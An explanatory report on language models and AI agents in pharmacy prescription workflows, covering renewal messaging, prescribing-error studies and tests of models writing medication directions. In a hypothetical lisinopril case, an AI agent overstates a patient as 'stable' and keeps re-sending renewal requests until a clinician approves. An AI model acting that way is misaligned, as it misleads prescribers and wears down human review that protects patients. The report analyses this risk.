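# Safety of AI in pharmacy and prescription workflows

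## How does a prescription reach a patient, and where does AI take part?

A prescription is a clinician's instruction to a pharmacy to supply a medicine to a patient who lives outside hospital. It is one type of medication order, a term that covers any instruction to supply or give a medicine, whether on a hospital ward or at home. Ordinarily, only a prescriber, a person licensed to do so, may authorise a prescription. It then passes through several computer systems and several people before the patient takes the medicine, and someone can introduce or catch a mistake at each step.

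Language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text, are now used along much of this route. They answer patients' questions about medicines, type up directions for labels, compare requests with records and ask doctors for renewals. Utah has let companies use AI to authorise renewals. How much can go wrong depends heavily on which step the software handles and who reviews its output before the medicine leaves the pharmacy.

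### From the decision to the medicine

Suppose a doctor in the United States prescribes a patient 10 mg of Lipitor, a brand of the cholesterol-lowering drug atorvastatin. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* repeats Aronson's list of a prescription's normal features: the recipient, the drug, its formulation, the dose, the route into the body, and the timing, frequency and duration of treatment. Aronson defines a prescription error as a mistake in writing the prescription that makes any of these features wrong.

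The doctor enters all this in the patient's health record, the clinic's electronic file of diagnoses, notes, test results and medicines. Most US prescribers have a prescribing module inside that record. According to *A Decade of Data Examined*, from ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, 92% of prescribers sent prescriptions electronically in 2020, up from 7% in 2008, and virtually all pharmacies could receive them. The directions to the patient, which pharmacists call the Sig, are still sent as free text, which can leave the pharmacy unsure what the prescriber meant. *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* (Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues, 2018) examined this problem in 25,000 prescriptions from 22,152 prescribers.

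The clinic sends the prescription as a message in a standard format called SCRIPT, which the National Council for Prescription Drug Programs maintains. For drugs covered by Medicare Part D, the federal drug insurance mainly for older people, CMS's *E-Prescribing* requires a newer version of the format starting January 1, 2028. Most SCRIPT messages travel over a network run by the company Surescripts, which connects nearly every pharmacy and most prescribers in the US. Surescripts reports that the network carried 2.6 billion electronic prescriptions in 2024.

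Surescripts' *E-Prescribing Message Flows* describes how an electronic prescription travels from clinic to pharmacy. The clinic's software sends the prescription as a message to the network, which validates it and either returns an error or routes it to the pharmacy's software. The pharmacy's software validates the message again and reports back. Both checks cover only the message, so the pharmacy is responsible for judging whether the drug suits the patient.

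Pharmacy technicians may have to retype even electronic prescriptions. *The Hidden Role of Community Pharmacy Technicians in Ensuring Patient Safety* describes some pharmacies where technicians printed the prescription and typed its details into the pharmacy's own system, and others where the details were filled in automatically. The technicians who printed prescriptions said they did so partly to prevent typing errors. Technicians also have to turn prescribers' abbreviations and jargon into short, standard directions that patients can follow, as *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* explains.

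Then comes pharmacist verification, the pharmacist's check that the prescription is valid and safe to dispense. US rules for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, give a good picture of its clinical side. Under eCFR's *Prospective drug review*, the federal regulation on the subject, someone must review the therapy before the pharmacy fills each prescription, and the review must screen for:

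- two drugs of the same class whose combined daily dose is risky or wasteful
- a disease that the drug could worsen, or that could alter the drug's effect
- a harmful interaction with another drug
- a wrong dose
- a treatment that is too long or too short
- an allergy
- signs of abuse or misuse, including taking too little

The regulation defines dosage as strength times quantity, divided by the days the supply should last. Thirty 10 mg tablets for thirty days come to 10 mg a day. If a technician types fifteen days by mistake, the same tablets come to 20 mg a day, so a correct prescription looks like a doubled dose.

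The quality of this screening depends on what the pharmacist can see. A dispensing record lists the medicines that pharmacies have supplied, without laboratory results or clinical notes. It can also be limited to a single pharmacy. *Clinical Pharmacy Services Enhanced by Electronic Health Record (EHR) Access* reports that pharmacists saw only what their own pharmacy had dispensed until medication review services brought in a fuller list. Access to test results remains limited, according to *Identifying patient data that should be available in community pharmacies*. The Medicaid regulation requires a reasonable effort to keep a patient profile with diseases, allergies and a full medication list. But a pharmacist with only the dispensing record would not see that a patient who has taken a drug for years had an abnormal kidney test last month.

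If nothing stops the prescription, the pharmacy dispenses the medicine, which in this example is generic atorvastatin because the doctor allowed substitution. For Medicaid patients, the pharmacist must offer advice on how to take the medicine, its common severe side effects and what to do about a missed dose. The pharmacy can then tell the prescriber whether the patient collected all, part or none of the medicine.

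### Refills, renewals and the messages behind them

A patient who runs out of a medicine may need a refill or a renewal. A refill is a further supply that the existing prescription already allows. A renewal is a new authorisation to continue the medicine once the old prescription has expired or has no refills left. *Refill vs Renewal* (Gomez, 2026), a US Army pharmacy's notice for patients, explains that a patient can request a refill without contacting the provider, but a renewal requires the provider to evaluate the patient's condition and write a new prescription. The stakes differ because only a renewal involves a new medical decision. News reports often use "refill" for both. For example, Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) uses "renew" in its headline but describes the same permission in its text as one to authorise refills.

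A refill needs no electronic message to the prescriber at all, as Surescripts' *RxRenewal* notes. A renewal usually does, and so do changes and cancellations. Surescripts' *E-Prescribing* lists the core messages by direction:

| Message | Sender | Who decides on it | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prescription (NewRx) | Prescriber | The prescriber has already authorised it; the pharmacist verifies it before dispensing | An acknowledgement or an error notice |
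| Renewal request (RxRenewalRequest) | Pharmacy | Prescriber, or an authorised stand-in | Approved, approved with changes, replaced, denied, pending |
| Change request (RxChangeRequest) | Pharmacy | Prescriber | Approved, approved with changes, validated, denied, pending |
| Cancellation (CancelRx) | Prescriber | Pharmacy | Approved or denied |

The new prescription is the simplest of these. It goes from "the prescribing system to the pharmacy system" (Surescripts, *NewRx*), and the receiving side always returns a status, an error or a verification.

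For a renewal, the pharmacy sends the prescriber a request that names the medicine it has been dispensing and may suggest a number of refills. The prescriber can approve the request as sent, approve a different number of refills, replace the prescription with an altered one, refuse with a reason, or hold the request and give a date for an answer. Surescripts advises prescribers to review every request and reply within 48 hours, after which the pharmacy can send what ONC describes as a follow-up request. If the prescriber is away briefly, an authorised agent may answer in the prescriber's name. If that isn't possible, another prescriber may answer in their own name. Controlled drugs have stricter signing rules.

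Under Surescripts' *RxRenewal*, a clinic's software may not automatically answer a renewal request without giving the receiver a chance to review it. Nearly all the exceptions are automatic refusals for obvious reasons, such as the patient's death. As worded, though, the rule covers only replies to pharmacies. If the patient asks the clinic for the renewal, it can go out as an ordinary new prescription, which the rule doesn't cover.

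The refill field is also counted differently in new prescriptions and approved renewals. In a new prescription it excludes the first supply, so 30 tablets with 3 refills means four dispensings and 120 tablets. In an approved renewal the same field counts every dispensing, so 30 tablets with a 3 in that field means three dispensings and 90 tablets. Surescripts tells software makers to make the difference clear to whoever approves the renewal request.

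A pharmacist with doubts about a prescription can send the prescriber an electronic change request. Surescripts' *RxChange* allows these requests for reasons such as unclear directions, a drug being out of stock, or an insurer requiring prior approval. The pharmacist may propose a generic, a different quantity, a safer dose or another drug. A pharmacy can also ask prescribers to confirm their credentials, and a response of "validated" means they are confirmed. Once the prescriber approves a change of medicine, the response becomes the new prescription and the pharmacy should stop dispensing the old one.

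To cancel a prescription, the prescriber sends the pharmacy a message to inactivate it and dispense no more of it, according to Surescripts' *CancelRx and CancelRx Response*. The pharmacy has to answer, and ONC notes that it may deny the request, with a code for the reason. So a doctor who stops a drug in the health record cannot assume that the pharmacy has stopped dispensing it. Surescripts counted 277.8 million cancellation requests in 2025.

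### How a hospital order differs

In hospital, the order usually stays inside one institution. A clinician enters it in a computerised order system, the hospital pharmacy reviews and prepares it, and a nurse generally gives the dose. At home, as the *Patient Safety Primer* points out, patients or their caregivers do this last step. Hospitals therefore use more technology at this step. MedPro Group's *Tackling Medication Errors in Hospitals* mentions bar codes that staff scan when they give a drug, automated dispensing cabinets and programmable infusion pumps. ASHRM's *Medication Safety Tip Sheet* (2025), from a society of healthcare risk managers, adds the nurse's traditional check of five "rights": medication, dose, time, route and patient.

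Hospitals also monitor patients more closely. PowerPak, a training provider, adapts its list of hospital medication steps from guidelines by the pharmacists' society ASHP, and the list includes monitoring and discharge after administration. An outpatient on a repeat medicine may have nobody monitoring them between renewals, so the renewal is an important chance to notice that something has changed.

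### Why people want to automate it

The most obvious complaint is delay. The pharmacy professor David Nau told Drug Topics that patients often learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them. Pharmacies can then spend hours contacting clinics for a renewal. If a clinic takes the full 48 hours to reply, a patient who has already run out goes two days without medicine unless someone finds a stopgap.

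Pharmacists and prescribers also complain about workload. In a survey published by Surescripts (2025), 81% of pharmacists cited difficulty getting a response from the prescriber. The survey covered prior authorisation (the insurer's consent before it will pay) rather than renewals, so it is indirect evidence here, but the same people handle both kinds of request. Telephone calls add to the workload. UPMC Enterprises, the venture arm of a Pennsylvania health system, reports that automatic follow-up messages in a pilot spared its pharmacies more than 4,000 calls a month.

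UPMC Enterprises says that nearly 30% of patients never pick up their prescription, and that half of those on long-term treatment do not take it as prescribed. Faster renewals can help with only some of these cases. They do not help someone who leaves a first prescription at the counter because of its price. Developers of renewal software can most credibly claim to help patients who take their medicine faithfully until the authorisation lapses, because the gap in their treatment is purely administrative.

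### Five degrees of AI involvement

A language model by itself only produces text. It is a type of generative AI, which *Applications of AI in pharmacy practice* (Krol, The Pharmaceutical Journal) describes as deep-learning models that create original content. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can also send messages, make phone calls or place orders. For prescriptions, the most important question is how much such a system may do before a person has to act. Current uses fall into five levels: the AI advises, drafts, checks, sends a request for approval, or authorises.

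AI that only gives advice has the least authority over a prescription, but its advice can reach patients without going through a clinician. UC San Diego Health has a voice system that phones patients before a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut and uses their health records to give tailored instructions, including guidance on medication. Amazon's Health AI gives guidance on symptoms and treatments. It went live in January 2026 for members of One Medical, the company's primary care service (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Amazon says it can also answer questions about a member's own medicines once the member has given it access to their record.

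At the second degree, the AI writes something that staff then use. The clearest documented case is from 2024 and concerns the typed directions at Amazon Pharmacy. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes a system that turns the prescriber's shorthand into proposed directions for the patient. It does this at the step where a technician would otherwise type the whole text, before the pharmacist's verification.

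A checking system compares a request with a record and flags or blocks anything that does not match. ActiumHealth, which automates patients' calls to clinics, advertises one in *Prescription Refill Automation*. The company says its AI reads the list of active medicines in the patient's chart and blocks requests for drugs not on it before staff see them.

Consumer health assistants have moved into renewals at the fourth degree, asking a clinician for approval. Amazon's Health AI can send a renewal request to a member's One Medical provider, and the patient can then choose to get the medicine from Amazon Pharmacy or another pharmacy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*, Amazon has since opened the assistant to US consumers through its website and shopping app, and the assistant reads their records through state health information exchanges.

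Telephone systems do similar work. ActiumHealth's *Health System Deflects 68% of Rx Calls with AI* describes a ten-hospital system in Indiana and Ohio that moves callers from the telephone to a web form linked to their health record. The company says this kept 68% of incoming calls away from staff. Pharmacies also have telephone agents. Lumistry (2026) announced one in April that talks with callers instead of using the usual keypad menu, and the company lists refill requests among the common uses of such agents. If the caller has a refill left, the pharmacy can act on the request without the prescriber; otherwise, the call has to become a renewal request.

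At the fifth degree, the AI makes the decision that a prescriber would otherwise make. The documented example is Utah's pilot, under which the company Doctronic may use AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. The fifth degree is not always clearly distinct from the lower ones. For example, ActiumHealth also advertises "auto-approve logic" for low-risk medicines such as statins (the class that includes Lipitor), with criteria such as a clinic visit in the past six months. Whether such a renewal is the software's decision or the clinic's depends on who set the criteria and whose name goes on the prescription.

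## How do wrong prescription requests arise and reach clinicians?

A wrong request usually arises because whoever writes it lacks a fact that someone else knows or a record contains. For example, a ward doctor stops a tablet and nobody tells the pharmacy. Prescribing software without language models has let such errors through for decades, and most of the evidence comes from those systems.

### How often ordinary electronic prescribing goes wrong

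Nanji and colleagues provide a baseline error rate for outpatient prescriptions, as reported in I.M. Matters (2011), a publication for internists. A panel of clinicians reviewed 3,850 computer-generated prescriptions that a pharmacy chain in three US states received over four weeks in 2008. The panel found 466 errors in 452 of the prescriptions (11.7%). About a third of the errors (163) could have harmed the patient. The panel rated 68 of those as serious and none as life-threatening.

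A few years earlier, *Outpatient prescribing errors and the impact of computerized prescribing* (Gandhi, Weingart and Seger, 2005) had found errors in 8% of prescriptions at four primary care practices that used handwriting and basic software. The practices and years differ too much to show that computers increased errors, but they clearly hadn't eliminated them.

The best-known hospital study is Koppel, Metlay and colleagues' *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005). Between 2002 and 2004 they surveyed 261 junior doctors at one teaching hospital, ran five focus groups and 32 interviews, and watched doctors and nurses at work. They found 22 ways the order system made medication errors easier. For example, it scattered a patient's medicines over several displays, so doctors could not see them together. Three quarters of the junior doctors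 reported seeing each of these risks.

Critics quoted in American Medical News (2005) objected that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital no longer used it. *Patient Safety/Quality*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), similarly noted that one hospital and one product may not represent the industry. These are fair objections to the frequencies, which also rest on what doctors remembered seeing, but they weaken the list of error types less. In an English hospital in 2018, investigators again found one patient's stay split across separate screens.

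HSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems and safe discharge* links electronic prescribing with a fall of more than 50% in medication errors. The case for it is strong, but the mix of errors changes. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?* cites a comparison by Franklin and Puaar at a London teaching hospital. Electronic orders there had fewer wrong doses and fewer illegible or incomplete entries than paper ones, but more duplicates, omissions, wrong drugs and wrong formulations.

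Error rates also depend a lot on how each clinic or hospital sets up its software. In Nanji's sample, they ranged from 5.1% to 37.5% depending on the prescribing system. Klein, Tsanas and colleagues (2025) found that even NHS trusts with the same system differed considerably in how well it guarded against prescribing errors. England has no core national safety standards for designing or buying these systems, according to *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report from HSIB's successor, HSSIB. *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?* (Bone, 2026) repeats an estimate that medication errors cause 712 deaths a year in England and contribute to 1,708 more.

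### Wrong patient, wrong drug, wrong dose

A doctor with the wrong chart open can write a valid order for the wrong patient. Baysari and Raban, who discuss evidence from the US and Australia, describe this error and another in which doctors order under a colleague's log-in because the colleague had not logged out of a shared computer. An order written in the wrong chart still names a real patient and a real drug, and only the doctor knows which patient they meant, so the pharmacy's software has no basis for rejecting it unless the drug conflicts with something in the named patient's profile. After a log-in mix-up, the patient may get the right medicine, but the pharmacist's questions go to the colleague, who never saw the patient.

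Similar drug names cause another kind of error. In May 2024 a three-week-old baby in England died after a doctor prescribed sodium acid phosphate instead of sodium chloride, at about five times the recommended dose for her size. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that the doctor confirmed in court that they had picked the wrong drug from a drop-down menu. Here too, only the prescriber knew what was intended. If an order also states the reason for treatment, the pharmacist can at least compare the drug with it.

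The wrong drug name can also get into a patient's allergy record. Some NHS staff recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, which isn't an antibiotic but appears just above penicillin in an alphabetical list. Doctors then prescribed penicillins to patients who had reported their allergy. HSSIB reports life-threatening reactions and at least one death. Software that compares each new order with the allergy list will miss this error because the list itself is wrong. The patient knows about the penicillin allergy but may never hear that it was recorded incorrectly. A hospital pharmacist reported the hazard in 2019, six years before the national alert.

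Julia Scott, a pharmacist and informatics officer at an NHS trust, expects AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, to become a new source of misheard drug names. She told The Pharmaceutical Journal that a scribe could transcribe "penicillin" as "penicillamine", much as staff used to mishear spoken orders. Her example is hypothetical, but a misheard word in a note could easily become the basis of a later request.

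A wrong dose is often one that was right for another patient or at another time. HSSIB describes a four-year-old girl who received ten times the intended dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting, on five occasions over one weekend. A scan then showed a new bleed in her brain. The prescriber knew the intended dose, but the prescribing system accepted a different one. The hospital had adapted the system's adult settings for children without a clear, shared understanding of the hazards.

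In the community, wrong requests more often come from an outdated medication list. *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists* describes a patient who received twice the necessary amount of apixaban, an anticoagulant, for two months because the list still showed 5 mg once a day instead of 2.5 mg. Both are ordinary tablet strengths, so a pharmacist would have needed to know about the change to question the dose. In Koppel's study, some junior doctors instead mistook a display of the pharmacy's stock for a guide to dosing.

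### Contradictions and duplicates

An electronic prescription combines structured fields, which software can process, with free text, which people have to read, and the two can contradict each other. Singh, Mani and colleagues, in *Prescription errors and outcomes related to inconsistent information*, treated this mismatch as a separate type of error and enrolled hospital pharmacists to report examples over four months. In Nanji's sample, conflicting information made up 15.7% of all errors. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* found that inaccurate directions were the most common cause of errors that needed a pharmacist's intervention.

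Some new electronic prescriptions contain instructions to stop the drug they order. *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions* (Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues, 2018) searched 1.4 million new prescriptions from one week in November 2016 for instructions to stop or change a medicine, and found them in 9,735. Most of the instructions were in the notes field, but eight were in the drug name field, including "Vistaril oral 25 mg capsule discontinued". A new prescription is a request to supply a drug, but this text is an instruction to stop it, and only the prescriber knows which is right. Software that reads only the structured fields would process the order.

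Many duplicate prescriptions arise when a prescriber notices a mistake, sends a second prescription and asks the pharmacy in a note to ignore the first. In one message in Yang's sample, the prescriber asked the pharmacy to cancel a prescription "sent a few minutes ago". In another, the prescriber explained that a drug ordered once daily should have been twice daily. About 18% of the instructions concerned orders sent in error. Because the request to ignore the first prescription is in the second one's notes, a pharmacist who overlooks them has two valid prescriptions to fill, and the patient could be treated twice.

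Duplicate orders also occur in hospitals. Koppel and colleagues reported that separate ordering functions made double doses easier. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* drew on 2,522 medication errors and found that duplicates were among the most frequent problems, along with wrong doses and orders that did not reach their intended destination. Analysts could assign a cause in only 403 cases, or 31%, because the reports were often too poor to explain what went wrong.

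### Medicines that someone has already stopped

The most important wrong renewal requests are for medicines that a doctor has stopped. *Pharmacy dispensing of electronically discontinued medications* (Allen and Sequist, 2012) followed 30,406 adults whose doctors had stopped a long-term medicine in the electronic record. The pharmacy dispensed 1,218 (1.5%) of the 83,902 stopped medicines at least once in the next twelve months. The rate ranged from 0.9% for the diabetes drug metformin to 2.5% for metoprolol, a heart and blood pressure drug, according to Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacies Sometimes Dispense Discontinued Medications*.

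This is probably an underestimate. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* points out that the study counted only the medical group's internal pharmacy, so it missed patients who collected the old drug elsewhere. *Evaluation of the frequency of dispensing electronically discontinued medications and associated outcomes* (Copi, Kelley and Fisher, 2018) found a rate of 5% in an academic health system.

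The harm is real but harder to measure. Sequist said in a hospital news release that 12% of the refilled drugs caused some potential harm. HealthDay's *Discontinued Meds May Still Get Dispensed*, which quoted the release, lists effects including nausea, low blood pressure and possible allergic reactions. *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* (2023) cites a figure of 34% for high risk of potential harm. Both figures are for potential harm, but Lourenco, Bursua and Groo (2016) describe five actual cases, two of which contributed to bad patient outcomes.

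The electronic cancellation message, CancelRx, has existed since 2010, but for years few doctors used it. The clinic's software and the pharmacy's must both support it, and neither side had much reason to adopt it first. As a result, some doctors typed cancellations into new prescriptions instead. Yang's team, which included Surescripts staff, found that these made up 0.7% of the sample, and that more than a third of them involved a high-risk drug or one with a confusable name. The network carried an average of 4.1 million new prescriptions a day, so the same share would come to roughly 28,000 a day.

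When both the clinic and the pharmacy have CancelRx, cancellation mostly works. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* cites a pilot by Pitts and colleagues in which 92.4% of the medicines stopped in the clinic's record also became inactive in the pharmacy's software. A study by Chui and colleagues found a 93% success rate and much faster delivery of the cancellation messages. One weak point is matching the message to the right prescription. According to *CancelRx implementation*, the software can do this automatically only "in some instances".

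The 93% success rate for CancelRx can't be compared directly with Allen and Sequist's result, because the studies measured different things. The CancelRx studies measured whether the pharmacy's software registered the stop. Allen and Sequist measured whether the patient got the drug, and found that 98.5% of stopped medicines were never dispensed again, even though CancelRx did not yet exist. Many prescriptions stay active by mistake and do no harm, presumably because the patient has understood the change and never asks for more. An automated requester can remove that protection by requesting the medicine when the patient would not.

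HSIB traced a failure in the care of Ann Midson, who was 75, seriously ill with cancer and injecting herself daily with the anticoagulant dalteparin. On a Friday afternoon in March 2018, her GP practice issued a repeat prescription for 30 more days of dalteparin. She went into hospital that evening. On Sunday morning, a junior doctor stopped the dalteparin in the hospital's system and prescribed apixaban tablets to spare her the injections. Staff had not entered the medicines she took at home, so the summary for the hospital pharmacy did not list dalteparin as stopped. The discharge summary listed apixaban but also omitted that dalteparin had been stopped.

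On Monday the community pharmacy supplied the dalteparin from Friday's prescription. It had no record of the apixaban, because the hospital had dispensed it. The patient took both drugs for two weeks. The practice pharmacist, who would normally have compared the two lists, was on holiday. Her GP added apixaban to her repeat medicines without seeing the interaction warning on the screen. An out-of-hours GP wrote down warfarin, an anticoagulant she wasn't taking. Fifteen days after she left hospital, a hospice nurse noticed the two drugs at her home. She died three days later. HSIB says the combination possibly caused bleeding, though a later examination found no evidence of a bleed at the time of death.

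An outdated medication list also omits any drugs the hospital has added. HSSIB describes a man with diabetes who started insulin in hospital but had taken none in the 17 days since going home. The organisations treating him used prescribing systems that did not share information. Software that renewed everything on his old list would have seemed helpful but left out the insulin he needed.

### Requests nobody made, and requests to the wrong prescriber

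Pharmacy software can send a renewal request because a set date has arrived, without any sign that the patient wants the medicine. In a published reply to Allen and Sequist, the North Carolina physician James Villier blamed pharmacies' attempts to automate refills. His letter gives his opinion as a practising doctor and doesn't count such requests, but the mechanism is plausible. Nobody asks the patient, who could say that they have stopped taking the drug. The clinician may reasonably read the request as a sign that the patient is still taking it.

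A correct request can also go to the wrong person. A pharmacy naturally sends it to the prescriber named on the old prescription, who may since have handed the patient over to a colleague. One note in Yang's sample told the pharmacy to stop a previous provider's prescription because the patient had a new one. Without that note, the pharmacy could have asked the previous provider for a renewal, and that provider's record might still have shown the old treatment. The request would not have reached the new prescriber, who would have known about the change.

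### A stopped blood pressure tablet comes back

Suppose a woman has taken lisinopril for her blood pressure for five years. (The case is invented.) She goes into hospital with an infection, and a blood test shows high potassium. Lisinopril can raise potassium, and too much of it can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the hospital doctor stops the drug and explains why in the discharge summary. The hospital did not write her original prescription, and no cancellation goes to the pharmacy. A week later, the information about her lisinopril looks like this:

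| Record or person | What is there | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital record | The stop and the high potassium result | Any link to the pharmacy |
| Discharge summary | The stop, in a paragraph of text | An entry in the clinic's medicine list |
| Clinic's medicine list | Lisinopril, still active | The stop and the hospital's blood test |
| Pharmacy profile | Lisinopril, collected on time, no refills left | The stop and all test results |
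| The patient | A memory of being told to stop | Whether a doctor has since restarted it |

An AI agent at the pharmacy finds that a patient's long-term medicine has no refills left and writes to the clinic. It describes her as stable on lisinopril 20 mg daily for five years, with regular collections and no interacting drugs on file. This is an accurate summary of the pharmacy's profile except for the word "stable", a statement about her health that the agent based on her record of collecting tablets.

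Her own doctor is away, so the request joins dozens of others in a covering doctor's queue. He opens the clinic's list, sees lisinopril marked as active at the same dose, and approves the request. The pharmacist then verifies the new prescription, because the dose is normal, there is no duplicate, and the pharmacist cannot see the potassium result. When the pharmacy texts her that the tablets are ready, she may well assume that a doctor has decided she should start taking them again.

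The covering doctor could have opened the discharge summary, and the pharmacist could have asked about the patient's hospital stay, but each had some reason to think somebody else had already checked. The record ends up with two approvals, both from people who did not know about the blood test.

### What an AI agent adds

A technician could have sent the same request, and Ann Midson's case involved no AI. An agent that works from the same incomplete records inherits their errors and can make them worse in several ways.

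Speed is one reason wrong prescription requests get through. Clinics and pharmacies update their lists slowly, so a request sent the moment a prescription lapses is more likely to arrive before the correction. In the Midson case, the hospital's discharge document reached her GP on day five, but the pharmacy had already supplied the old drug on day four. Delay is a nuisance to most patients, but it occasionally gives the right information time to arrive.

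Even if an agent is no less accurate than a person, it can send clinicians more wrong requests because it sends more requests overall. Suppose one renewal request in 50 is for a medicine that has been stopped. A technician who sends 50 requests a day would send one wrong request, while an agent that sends 2,000 would send 40, and clinicians would have to find them among 1,960 correct ones. The share of wrong requests may also rise if the agent requests renewals for patients who would never have requested them.

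Repeated requests can also make a wrong approval more likely. A clinic's reply may be unclear, such as "pending" or a note that the patient should discuss the drug at her next visit. A technician might stop asking or telephone the clinic, but an AI agent whose task is to obtain an answer may ask again, and a different covering doctor may see each request. Suppose each doctor has a 90% chance of catching the error, independently of the others. The chance of a wrong approval is 10% after one request, but rises to about 27% (1 − 0.9³) if the agent keeps asking until one doctor approves or three have refused, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

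Fluent text may be the hardest of these problems to notice. In Nanji's sample, omitted information, such as a missing dose or duration, made up 60.7% of the errors, while clinically incorrect information made up 7.5%. But the published percentages imply that about 29% of the omissions could have caused harm, compared with about 63% of the clinically incorrect entries. A pharmacist can see that a dose field is empty and phone the clinic. If a language model fills the field with a plausible number, the order looks complete but may be wrong. Similarly, the word "stable" in the lisinopril request hides the absence of a recent blood test.

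An agent could also make some of these errors rarer. If it can read the discharge summary, it might notice the sentence about potassium that a busy doctor missed. It could ask every patient whether anyone has changed their medicines, which few pharmacies have time to do by telephone. Scott hopes AI will flag mismatches such as penicillamine for a chest infection. Whether an agent helps or harms depends a lot on which records it can read and what it does when those records conflict.

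Incident reports are unlikely to settle the question soon. The NHS's national reporting service has a category for digital problems that includes automation and AI. But HSSIB found only 127 incidents in the service that staff attributed to electronic prescribing, and many had blank answers or unclear descriptions. Bryony Dean Franklin, a professor of medication safety, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that staff report only about 1 in 100 prescribing errors. Errors that began with an AI request could be even harder to find, because the approved prescription would carry a doctor's name.

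## What mistakes do language models make with medicines?

Incident reports contain little information about AI errors, so most of the evidence comes from tests. Researchers give a language model a question, a patient's record or a simulated clinic, then use clinicians' judgments or scoring rules to assess whether its output is right. Published results range from near-perfect scores to failure on more than half the tasks, partly because the tests measure different things.

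Three measures are easy to confuse: the share of test questions a model answers correctly, the share of orders it completes correctly in a record system, and harm to patients. To complete an order, the model has to find the patient, read the results and send a valid order, so it can do well on questions and badly on orders. Neither score measures how many patients would be harmed, because a pharmacist may stop a wrong order and many wrong orders do no damage. Utah's trial reports a fourth measure, the agreement rate, which is how often a reviewing clinician reached the same decision as the AI.

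Test questions on medical knowledge no longer separate the best models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical tests and reports that leading models have largely mastered one widely used older set of questions. Some of that success may come from familiar wording. Bedi and colleagues rewrote questions from the US medical licensing exam so that the right answer became "none of the above", and accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 85% to 60% (cited in Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*).

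### Filling in what the prescriber left out

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Most directions for tablets include "by mouth", so a model tends to add those words even if the prescriber gave no route. Researchers call such invented details hallucinations.

Amazon Pharmacy's researchers measured medication direction errors in 2024 with MEDIC, their system for typing patients' directions. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* gives the example of methotrexate capsules, where typing "once daily" instead of "once weekly" can kill the patient.

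MEDIC uses its language model only to pick out the dose, frequency and other parts of the prescriber's text. It then uses fixed rules to assemble the direction and check it against a database of medicines. If the text contradicts the database, gives two values for one part or has no frequency, MEDIC stops and leaves the direction to the technician.

The researchers compared MEDIC with two systems that write the whole direction, using 1,200 prescriptions. Experts looked for errors that could have become near misses, meaning errors that someone catches before they reach the patient. A model trained on 1.5 million past directions produced 1.51 times as many as MEDIC. Claude, a general model from Anthropic, produced 4.38 times as many, even with ten worked examples in its instructions. Claude also made 5.87 times as many errors that pharmacists judged severe as MEDIC did, though the plausible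 range is wide (2.1 to 19). In one case, Claude added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could have been a lethal overdose.

MEDIC's rules let it write a direction in about 80% of cases. In those cases, the model trained on 1.5 million directions did better, with 0.58 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC. MEDIC did better overall because it produced no directions for the remaining, difficult cases, while the other model produced directions for those too and gave them high confidence scores. A pharmacy therefore couldn't have used those scores to decide which directions to check.

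Amazon then put MEDIC into live use, and near misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the pharmacy's previous software. This is encouraging, but it was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the pharmacy may have contributed. Near misses also include only the errors that pharmacists catch, so in principle the number could fall because pharmacists catch fewer. Amazon published ratios and keeps the underlying error rates confidential.

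*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* used general models from 2023, so its error ratios are out of date. It also describes a small check of ChatGPT4 and Gemini Pro from December 2023, in which both models gave the route as injection into muscle when the prescriber had not named one. Adding details from the medicines database improved some of their answers, but not in the hardest cases.

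### Mistakes in reviewing a whole patient

Invented facts were a small part of the problem when a model had a patient's whole record to work from. Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on NHS records from Cheshire and Merseyside. The model had to identify any problem with each patient's medicines and propose what to do. It had no reference works, and the records contained coded entries but no free-text notes. An experienced clinician marked its output for 277 patients. The team deliberately included many patients who were likely to have problems, so the results are not rates for ordinary patients.

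The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had none. But it correctly identified every problem in only 121 of the 206, and also proposed the right action in only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). A company could truthfully advertise such a system as detecting 100% of patients with a problem, even though its advice would be fully correct for fewer than half of all patients.

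The team found 178 separate failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence when information was missing | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate without consulting the specialist |
| A standard guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Advised a frail 80-year-old to restart every heart medicine she had stopped |
| Misunderstanding of how UK care works | 30 | Mistook two strengths of one drug for a duplicate |
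| Wrong facts | 25 | Described an angina drug as an opioid |
| Right aim, unsafe steps | 23 | Advised stopping a contraceptive pill before discussing a replacement |

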